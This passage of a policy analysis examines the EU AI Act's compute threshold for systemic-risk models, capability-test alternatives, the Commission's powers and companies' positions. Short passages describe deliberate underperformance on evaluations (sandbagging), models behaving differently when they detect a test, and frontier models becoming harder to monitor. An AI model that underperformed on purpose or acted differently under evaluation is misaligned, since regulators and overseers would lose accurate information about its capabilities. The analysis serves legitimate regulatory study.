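These proposals differ in the role they give the compute threshold. In a replacement design, test scores alone determine which models enter the stricter tier. In an optional design, the compute threshold stays, but providers can rely on test scores instead. In a two-stage design, providers must test models that exceed a compute threshold, and the scores determine whether the heavier duties apply. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a first filter comes closest to the two-stage design. In June 2025, Microsoft asked for the optional design, while Bitkom wanted capability tests in the long term and left open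 whether they should replace compute or supplement it.

### Microsoft's optional test

Microsoft called capability evaluations "the best metric" in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, but it wanted a capability test to be optional for now. The best models eventually score so high on a benchmark that the results no longer separate them, and developers soon move on to a new one. There was also no standard way to run benchmarks. Microsoft thought that a rule based entirely on them would leave companies unsure of their legal position.

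It took its example from the third draft of the Code of Practice, which had a category of "safely derived models". A company that modified a systemic-risk model would not have to repeat the Code's safety and security work if the new model met certain conditions. The original had to have gone through the full risk process and have no unresolved safety flaws, and the new model had to come directly from it, for example by fine-tuning or distillation. The company also needed good reason to expect no added risk. The exemption did not apply if the company aimed to increase the model's general capabilities or weaken its safeguards, or if it foresaw any new way for the model to cause systemic harm. The new model also could not score higher than the original on any state-of-the-art benchmark of general capability, apart from a negligible margin of error.

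Microsoft wanted to relax the condition on scores so that the new model would pass if it did no better than the original in a majority of relevant benchmark categories. It suggested six categories: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, reasoning over long inputs, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering.

There is a fair statistical case for some relaxation. Suppose a modification changes nothing important, but each benchmark has a 5% chance of showing a gain beyond the margin by luck. With 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one such result is 64% (1 − 0.95^20), so a harmless change would usually fail.

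Microsoft's remedy goes further than that problem requires. A majority of six is four, so the new model could beat the original by any amount in the other two categories. If those were autonomy and software engineering, it could become much better at hacking and still pass. The ban on deliberate capability gains would still apply, but it depends on what the company intended or could have expected. A cap on the gain in each category would deal with chance results without allowing large improvements in the skills that matter most.

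A modified model is also easier to test than a model being classified under Article 51, because it can be compared with an original that somebody has already assessed. To classify a model that isn't based on another, the AI Office would have to choose a reference model and a way of combining scores across benchmarks.

### Bitkom and dangerous capabilities

Bitkom wanted the AI Office to assess models for capabilities linked to systemic risk, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and advanced autonomy. These assessments would begin only once evaluation methods had matured and benchmarks saturated less quickly. Bitkom also recommended regularly replacing saturated benchmarks.

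Microsoft's categories describe general ability, which fits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities better than Bitkom's list of specific dangers. Bitkom's list is closer to the harms that the heavier duties are meant to prevent, but it would require very different tests. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the EU's categories of capabilities and tendencies, starting from the premise that developers did not design these benchmarks to measure systemic risk.

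Some tests of dangerous capabilities are so elaborate that running them on every general-purpose model would be wasteful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), for example, describes threat simulations in which novices attempt a core part of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates estimates how much the model helps.

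*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a compromise. Models would first undergo cheap tests of general capability, and only those that exceed a set score or that companies intend for high-risk uses would undergo the more expensive safety tests. The paper describes safety benchmarks as still under development, which supports Bitkom's view that this is a long-term project.

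### A worked test for Article 51

The most concrete proposal for a general capability test also comes from the Joint Research Centre's pool of outside experts. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, and MATH-level-5 has hard mathematics problems. HumanEval tests short programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test whether a model can work as an agent on software and machine-learning projects.

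To combine the results, they use a method from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*. It puts all benchmarks on a common scale and finds the weighted sum along which models differ most, which the experts interpret as general capability. They tried it on 33 models with the first four benchmarks and got this formula:

S = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × A + 1.98 × H − 5.25

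S is the capability score, and M, G, A and H are the shares of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2%, which gives a score of 0.99 with unrounded weights. The experts used GPT-4o as their reference model, so a model needed at least 0.99 to count as having high-impact capabilities. Nine of the 33 models reached that score, including GPT-4o.

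Most providers would not need to run all the tests. Under cut-offs the experts call illustrative, testing could stop after one benchmark for a model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro, and after three for a model scoring below 40% on GPQA-diamond or below 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models would take the programming and agent tests. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, passes the first stage with 73% on MMLU-Pro but fails the second with 36% on GPQA-diamond.

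The experts said their choice of GPT-4o as the reference model was also arbitrary, and it matters more than anything in the formula. With OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference, the required score would be 2.79, and only two of the 33 models would reach it. By July 2025 the experts considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic references than GPT-4o. They wanted the regulator to update the benchmarks and the required score every six months. Companies that now disagree over whether the compute threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 would then have a similar disagreement over the reference model at each update.

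The Joint Research Centre (2025) expected its six expert studies to inform the application of the Act, but Hobbhahn and colleagues left open whether their method was suitable for classifying models under Article 51. The Commission shows little sign of adopting such a test soon. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note seen by MLex listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to systemic-risk criteria.

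### How the designs would classify the same models

Some of the 33 models also have compute estimates, and the table shows where the designs would classify these models differently. It uses the experts' scores, with GPT-4o as the reference, and a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It assumes that under the optional design, providers choose whichever test suits them.

| Model | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Capability score | Replacement | Optional | Two-stage |
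|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 0.99 | In | In | In |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 | 0.94 | Out | Out | Out |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | 0.52 | Out | Out | Out |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33 | 1.83 | In | Out | Out |

Every design would exempt Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 405B, which the current presumption covers. Only the replacement design would bring in DeepSeek-V3, which scored well above GPT-4o with less than a tenth of the compute. Under the optional design, DeepSeek would have no reason to choose a test that would classify its model as a systemic risk. Microsoft did not specify who would choose, but if the provider did, Microsoft's proposal would remove false positives but no false negatives.

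The two-stage design has the same gap at 10^25 FLOP, but the compute threshold could be much lower if crossing it only triggered a cheap test. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding or shortening any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days to set up and run. Six benchmarks at that limit would cost about $6,000 plus staff time, whereas a 10^25 FLOP training run costs millions of dollars. A testing threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-V3 without automatically imposing the heavier duties on smaller developers.

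### Who tests, and when

Providers could run the tests themselves, since most already publish benchmark results. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator prescribe the procedure in detail, including the number of runs, and perhaps supply the software. If officials got a much better result from the same model with the same methods, the officials' result would override the provider's.

The AI Office would struggle to test every model itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office could instead check a sample of providers' results. The Commission's new powers include evaluating models before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

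Timing is a harder problem, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can't test the model until training is under way. Some of the heavier duties apply during training, including risk assessment and protection against theft of the model's parameters. If capability tests replaced the compute threshold, a developer might learn only at the end of a run that it should have been taking these precautions for months. Testing partly trained versions would give some warning, though later training can change the result considerably.

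Forecasts are not precise enough to classify a model before it can be tested. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicts models' ratings in a public comparison of chatbots from their release dates, then predicts benchmark scores from those ratings. This method can indicate roughly when leading models will reach a given score, but a company could reasonably object if the AI Office imposed duties on its unfinished model based on an industry trend.

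Even a test at release can come too early. According to Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market and in use. The two-stage design handles timing best, because the duties could apply provisionally from the compute estimate and lapse if the finished model scored low. In that case the provider would have taken unnecessary precautions, but only until the test.

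### Saturated benchmarks

Saturation is a particular problem for Article 51 because the article compares models with the most advanced ones, which are the first that a saturated benchmark fails to tell apart. For example, the best model in 2020 scored 43.9% on the original MMLU test, according to Understanding AI. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

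Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models were within one percentage point of its ceiling. MMLU would never have met that rule with a ceiling of 100%, so they would let the regulator set a lower ceiling for benchmarks with faulty questions. Models were also scoring highly on some of their own chosen benchmarks before the Commission published the study. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, had scored 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval nine months earlier.

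The problem had worsened by late 2026. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, wrote that many benchmarks had become obsolete. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, suggests testing models on unsolved problems, such as the open problems in FrontierMath. This would help researchers find the limits of the best models, but it would be hard to turn into a legal threshold. A regulator cannot know in advance how difficult an unsolved problem is, and once somebody publishes a solution, later models may have learned the solution.

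Composite indices last longer than single benchmarks because researchers can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate. The index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. That is precise enough to track progress over several years, but if the legal threshold were 153, the score would be a weaker basis for fines because the threshold would fall within the uncertainty range.

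### Manipulated and mistaken scores

Developers can also train on the questions in public benchmarks, and may do so by accident because the questions and answers circulate online. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid deliberate training on test items and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch it. Officials could make cheating harder by keeping some questions secret, but this would also make compliance harder, because providers could not run the whole test on their own.

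A legal threshold based on test scores gives some companies a reason to make their models underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. A small drop could be enough. Mistral Large 2 scored only 0.05 below GPT-4o on the experts' scale, equivalent to about 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond. A provider whose model is slightly above the threshold could lower its score by that much by training it to do worse on one subject.

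The experts expect concern for reputation to discourage providers from deliberately scoring low, since customers would think less of a model with a poor score. That works for a company that sells its most capable model using published benchmarks. The deterrent is weaker for a model near the threshold, where the drop in score is too small for customers to notice, or for a provider that sends one set of results to the AI Office and advertises results from different tests.

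Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expected models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating them. If so, a low score could be misleading even when the provider has been honest.

Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. Apollo Research makes separate forecasts for low and high effort because better prompts, tools and supporting software can raise an agent's results without changing the model. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that a regulator needs only a fair comparison between models, so it can test them all with the same moderately good setup.

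Their trial shows how a uniform setup can go wrong. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last among the 33 models, with a score of −2.66, although DeepSeek had built it from DeepSeek-V3, which came fifth. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and it kept reaching the output limit before it had submitted anything. The table also lists a score of 73% on MATH-level-5 for Llama 2 7B, a small older model, far above GPT-4o's 48%. That figure is very unlikely to be right, and it may be one of the few missing values that the experts estimated statistically.

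They acknowledge that the trial was only a proof of concept with known failures, and they recommend a much more rigorous process for any real use. The overall ranking was fairly stable. Removing any one benchmark changed the order of only about 20 of the 528 pairs of models. But a company near the threshold would care about its own place in the ranking, and R1's provider would have escaped the stricter tier because of a setting in the test software.

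### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about another way to measure capability, in a debate over voluntary limits on the pace of frontier development rather than the EU rule. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity after pre-training, which is another way of expressing a model's loss, or prediction error. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for labs to agree on successive limits, with safeguards before each step.

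Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with half the compute, the model's compute total falls but its perplexity does not change. However, perplexity does not capture the effects of later training. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In Lorica's example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

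Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. He noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of the post, a limit on pre-training would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and labs could use the time to find better training methods.

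Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. For example, a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Comparing companies' models is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently, although Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve this with a shared test set. They support perplexity limits despite these flaws, preferably alongside other measures.

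Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on how much such a limit would miss. It estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for closed frontier models.

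## The Commission's powers to move the line, exempt a model or designate one

The European Commission makes most of the decisions on the changes companies want. It can amend the 10^25 figure for all models through a delegated act. It can also accept a provider's rebuttal and exempt a single model from the stricter tier, or designate a model below the compute threshold.

### Changing the threshold by delegated act

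A delegated act lets the Commission amend an EU law without new negotiations between Parliament and the Council. Such an act can change only non-essential elements of the law, as LexisNexis notes.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts amending the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, which leaves the timing to its judgement. The article sets no date for a review, no test for deciding that the figure is out of date and no procedure for companies to request a change. By contrast, the Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

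The Commission can raise or lower the compute figure, and it can "supplement benchmarks and indicators". A new benchmark could give developers of models below 10^25 FLOP a measurable trigger for notification, which they now lack. It is less clear whether the Commission could drop compute altogether, as Google wanted in 2023, because the presumption and its use of compute are written into the Act itself. Replacing compute entirely would probably require Parliament and the Council to change the law.

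The Commission can also move the effective threshold by changing how providers count compute, while leaving the figure at 10^25 FLOP. If providers no longer had to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, for example, some models just above the threshold would fall below it. The counting rules are in guidelines that the Commission can rewrite on its own, within the limits of the Act's recital.

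A delegated act must follow the procedure in Article 97. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either institution can block the act by objecting within three months, as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, but neither can rewrite it. Either can also extend the period by three months. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.

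The Commission received this power for five years from 1 August 2024, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 97*. It renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

### A worked timetable

Microsoft's request of 23 June 2025 for a higher threshold by 2 August shows what the objection period means in practice. Suppose the Commission had drafted, adopted and notified an act on the very day of the request:

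| Date | Days after the request | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 0 | Request sent; Commission notifies the act (hypothetical) |
| 2 August 2025 | 40 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 23 September 2025 | 92 | Normal objection period ends |
| 23 December 2025 | 183 | Objection period ends if extended |

Even at that impossible speed, the change would have come 52 days late unless both Parliament and the Council had waived their right to object. Without both waivers, the Commission had to notify an act by 2 May to meet the August date. Counting from France's request of 20 January, it would have had 102 days to consult national experts, choose a number and adopt the act, which was tight but conceivable.

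The objection period also gives companies some warning, which would matter most if the Commission lowered the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, so a cut to 5 × 10^24 FLOP could start the two-week period on the same day for every provider with a model between the old and new thresholds. The Commission would probably need to include a transition period in the act.

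### Bitkom's schedule of reviews

Bitkom wanted scheduled reviews instead of reviews "when necessary". It recommended reassessing the systemic-risk threshold every six months and reviewing the threshold for general-purpose models at least once a year.

The annual review of the 10^23 figure would be easy to arrange because that figure is only in the guidelines. The Commission could review the 10^25 figure every six months, but it could hardly change it that often. If a review started in January and led to an act in March, the new figure would take effect in June at the earliest, or in September if the objection period were extended. By September the next review would already be under way.

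With a calendar, companies would know when to expect a decision but not its outcome. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so a threshold that could change twice a year would make it harder for them to know which duties will apply to a finished model. In April 2026, Bertuzzi described the outdated threshold as an early test of how "regulatory adaptability meshes with legal predictability". Microsoft had weighed adaptability and predictability when it accepted a compute threshold for the near term, partly because a compute figure could give companies legal certainty.

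Bitkom also worried about legal certainty for companies that adapt other firms' models. It doubted that the Commission's guidelines alone would reassure them and wanted clearer wording in the Act. It proposed an Industry Advisory Council that the AI Office would have to consult, which could have given companies a formal say in each threshold review. Under Article 97, only Parliament and the Council of the EU can block a change.

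### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold can ask the Commission to exempt it. Under Article 52(2), the provider must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

A provider's main argument is that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission's guidelines require the provider to support this with whatever it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. If the model is unfinished, the provider can submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture and size, its training data and methods, the tools it is likely to use and how much text it can process at once.

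The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has an easier case than one whose model used 9 × 10^25, even if the two models have the same test scores.

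The guidelines do not specify how far behind the most advanced models a model must be for a rebuttal to succeed. Read literally, the Act's definition covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model slightly behind them would not be covered. The Commission instead asks whether the model is "amongst the most advanced models", but it has not defined how large that group is. A company planning a training run can estimate its compute fairly accurately but has little basis for predicting whether a rebuttal would succeed.

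A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safety measures, whether planned or already in place, as grounds for this argument, because it considers that the model still poses risks the provider has to keep managing. The careful developer in Google's 2023 thought experiment could therefore use its precautions to meet the duties of the stricter tier, but not to leave it.

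Under Article 52, the provider submits its arguments with the notification, which is often due before training starts, when the provider has only forecasts to support them. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that it may consider evidence submitted later, and that its decision can allow for uncertainty and set conditions for reassessing the model.

Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. It must also explain its final decision. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines sets a deadline for that decision, and the full duties apply while the provider waits. An exemption takes effect only when the provider learns of it, so if a model meets the condition in March and the Commission accepts the rebuttal in September, the provider must comply with the duties for those six months. If the Commission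 instead rejects the rebuttal in September, a provider that ignored the duties has been in breach since March.

A cautious provider will therefore set up the testing, security and incident reporting before it knows whether it needs them. This makes a rebuttal less valuable to small companies, the providers that most want to avoid those initial costs.

A provider whose model is exempted must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the same model later on other grounds.

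Models that start at the frontier and then fall behind have no clear way to leave the stricter tier. Article 52(5) lets providers request a reassessment only if the Commission designated their model, not if the model is in the tier because of its compute. The Commission's willingness to consider later evidence might help if a rebuttal is still pending. Otherwise, the provider of an overtaken model depends on the Commission raising the threshold. Models that reached the market before August 2025 may be in a better position. If their providers first notify the Commission of them in 2027, the guidelines' wording suggests that the Commission would compare them with the leading models of that year.

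Rebuttal was not among Bitkom's four recommendations on general-purpose models, and the support for it that Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 came from experts.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The European Commission acknowledges that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks. Article 52(4) lets it designate such models individually, placing them in the stricter tier without approval from Parliament or the Council.

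The Commission bases the decision on Annex XIII, which lists seven criteria:

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The size of the model |
| Training data | Its quality or quantity |
| Training compute | FLOP, or signs such as the cost, time or energy used |
| Inputs and outputs | Text, images and special types such as biological sequences |
| Capabilities | Test results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools |
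| Business reach | Presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| End users | The number of registered users |

The Act gives the criteria no weights and does not require a model to meet them all. The Commission must find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a moderately capable model with a huge audience could qualify. In the November 2023 text, having 10,000 business users was a trigger by itself, but that figure now supports only a finding that the model has a wide reach. The Commission can change the criteria through another delegated act, with the same objection period.

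After DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, Out-Law thought it "highly likely" that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream app like it, regardless of its training compute. An app with many users does well on several of the criteria, but officials might have neither test results nor customer numbers for a little-known model sold to businesses.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model, and the Commission can act without one.

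Both routes need people with the time and skill to examine models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced and warned that the Code of Practice could prove marginal if officials did not classify models correctly.

A designated provider's duties start when it learns of its designation. Until then, the Commission does not expect a provider below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or to follow the safety and security rules. This gives smaller developers more certainty than the literal text of Article 51 does.

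The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified the Commission but did not. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for the period in which it did not fulfil them.

A provider must wait six months after an Annex XIII designation before requesting a reassessment. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation, the provider must wait another six months from that decision before applying again. The Commission has to take each request into account, but it may decline to reassess the model, and it has no deadline for answering.

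### The Commission's record in 2025 and early 2026

The Commission indicated early that the threshold would change. In March 2025 it promised to clarify how it would classify models, with help from its Joint Research Centre. In a statement that spring, Thomas Regnier backed both adjusting the threshold and adding measures of capability. The guidelines of July 2025 gave the promised detail on counting compute and on procedure but left the threshold unchanged.

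On 30 July, three days before the duties began, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plan to update the threshold. The briefing was due on 18 September at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. The Board cannot veto a delegated act, but the governments its members represent could object in the Council. No new figure appears to have followed.

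According to Bertuzzi, the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law, and could revise the figure on its own through a delegated act. That is the most likely reason for the preference. The Commission writes a delegated act, and Parliament and the Council can only accept or block it. If the change had been part of the simplification package, they could have rewritten Article 51, and the change would have had to wait until they agreed on the rest of the package.

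The Digital Omnibus on AI also dealt mainly with a different problem. The European Union said the main reasons for it were late technical standards for high-risk AI systems and delays in setting up national supervision. Bitkom had wanted its review schedule written into the simplification package, which would have made the reviews a legal duty.

The separate route has not proved faster so far, since the omnibus became law in July 2026 and no new threshold has followed.

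The threshold review was on the Commission's internal list of priorities in February 2026, but procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models came first. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that a draft of those rules set out how the Commission would investigate suspected breaches, without adding new duties for companies. The Commission needed the rules before its powers to fine providers began in August, whereas the threshold review had no deadline.

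LexisNexis reported that it was unclear whether the low priority given to systemic-risk criteria ruled out adopting them that year. If those criteria meant new benchmarks or a revised Annex XIII, the Commission was prepared to reconsider the compute threshold before the capability measures that Regnier had said should accompany it.

By 9 April, the Commission had still not committed to an update. In May, its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page described the threshold as "currently under review".

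### The position in December 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's online edition of Article 51 gave that figure in late November 2026, and the rest of the public record is thin:

| Possible step | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Delegated act on the threshold or benchmarks | No draft or adopted act known |
| List of systemic-risk models | No published list known |
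| Accepted rebuttals | None known |
| Designations | None confirmed by the Commission |

Some websites report that the Commission has already designated particular models, but without its confirmation these reports are unreliable.

The lack of known rebuttals is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on them, and a provider may not want to reveal that its model lags behind the leaders. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with providers and planned to use formal powers only where those discussions proved insufficient. Officials and a company could settle a doubtful case this way without a formal decision.

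No list of systemic-risk models has appeared, although paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires the Commission to ensure that one is published and to keep it up to date. The Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but a list of names would reveal little about how a company trained its models. The list may be missing because the paragraph sets no date for the first edition.

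The list is useful to companies that modify another firm's model and cannot estimate the compute used to train it. For them, the amount of compute they can use before they count as providers is a hundred times higher if the original is a systemic-risk model, and without a list they may not know whether it is.

The Commission has meanwhile turned to enforcement. Safety incidents at AI labs prompted the first test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern how providers carry out their duties, so the Commission can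 pursue them without changing the threshold.

Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the rules in full. They also called for the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute use. Better checks would make any threshold more reliable, whether at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

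The AI Board met on 18 November and reviewed recent technological developments, but Uuk's account of it mentions no proposal on the threshold. The Board expects to meet again in early March 2027. For a new threshold to be in force by 2 August 2027, when the grace period for older models ends, the Commission has to notify Parliament and the Council by 2 May, or by 2 February to allow for an extended objection period.

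## How firms above, near and below the line positioned themselves

How much a company would gain from a higher threshold depends on how much compute it used to train its models. A modest increase would keep companies just above 10^25 FLOP, or about to reach it, out of the stricter tier, so they might be expected to ask for one. Companies far above it would still be in that tier, so they might be expected to ask for a different measure instead.

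Testing that explanation requires knowing where each company's models stood relative to the threshold when it stated its position, but few companies publish their training compute. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Outsiders can calculate figures for some Nvidia, DeepSeek and Alibaba models from the models' size and training data. Epoch AI inferred most of the available figures for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral from hardware, costs or test scores.

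These inferences can be far off. In its main database, Epoch AI treats "Confident" figures as accurate to within a factor of three, "Likely" ones to within ten and "Speculative" ones to within thirty. It uses slightly different labels in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, where it grades both of Mistral's entries "low-precision". If that is equivalent to "Likely", the true figure for Mistral Large 2, estimated at 2.1 × 10^25, could be anywhere from 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26.

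Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just below the Act's threshold of 10^25. When Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute from benchmark scores alone, it got 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place the model above the threshold.

"Far above" is also a loose description. In mid-2025, Meta's largest finished model had been trained with only about four times the threshold compute, so Meta had as much to gain as Mistral from raising the threshold to 10^26.

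### The largest developers

Anthropic has said the most about what should trigger regulation, though mainly in the United States. In July 2025 it proposed a transparency law for the largest developers, which lawmakers would identify by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Anthropic wanted to spare start-ups, and the law would have covered Anthropic itself.

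Revenue and spending are easy to check in a company's accounts, and one large training run would not put a young company in the stricter tier. But both measures describe the developer, not the model, so a company with little revenue could release a very capable model without meeting the revenue test. Microsoft had taken the opposite view of spending a month earlier, when its *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* called the amount invested in training "even further removed" from capability than compute or data.

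Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and called the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point", but worried that some powerful models might fall below it. It does not appear to have taken a public position on the EU figure. Microsoft, by contrast, asked for a higher EU threshold mainly because it was concerned about covering models that do not pose systemic risk.

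Anthropic may have little reason to fight over the compute threshold, because it already does some of what the stricter tier requires. GGI, an alliance of law and accounting firms, compares Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model with the EU's guidance on systemic risk, which suggests measures such as vetting users, monitoring misuse and withholding the model's parameters. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and promised to give outside evaluators desks and access inside the company. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that EU law already required much of what Amodei described, and that his post did not mention Europe.

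OpenAI has been similarly quiet about the EU threshold. In August 2025 it asked California to treat developers that sign the EU Code of Practice as complying with the state's rules. That suggests it cared more about avoiding having to follow several sets of rules than about which developers the EU's rules covered. In November 2026 its leaders proposed perplexity as another measure of capability, but for voluntary limits on frontier development.

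After the Act was adopted, Google objected mostly to the Code. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Google would sign the Code, but warned of departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets. No known later statement by Google repeats or withdraws its 2023 case for performance tests.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that month that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that it would slow the development and use of frontier models in Europe. He objected to the duties and did not ask for a different threshold. Meta still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

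xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the part meant for systemic-risk models. It called the Code's copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation. The company with the largest known training run therefore accepted the chapter that applies because of the compute threshold, and rejected the chapters that apply to general-purpose models of any size.

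### Mistral's models since 2024

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts 45 EU models above 10^23 FLOP but places only Mistral's above 10^25.

Mistral probably reached the threshold soon after negotiators agreed on it. The company released Mistral Large in February 2024, less than three months after the final trilogue. The table lists the public evidence on that model and its main successors.

| Model | Release | Main public evidence | Compute (10^25 FLOP) |
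|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Training cost and chip rental prices | 1.1 (Epoch AI) |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Cluster details and benchmark scores | 2.1 (Epoch AI) |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | None on compute | No estimate |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips | About 1 if training took three months |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months | About 2 (range 1 to 6) |

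The figures for Large 3 and Large 4 are calculations from hardware, not company figures or Epoch AI estimates.

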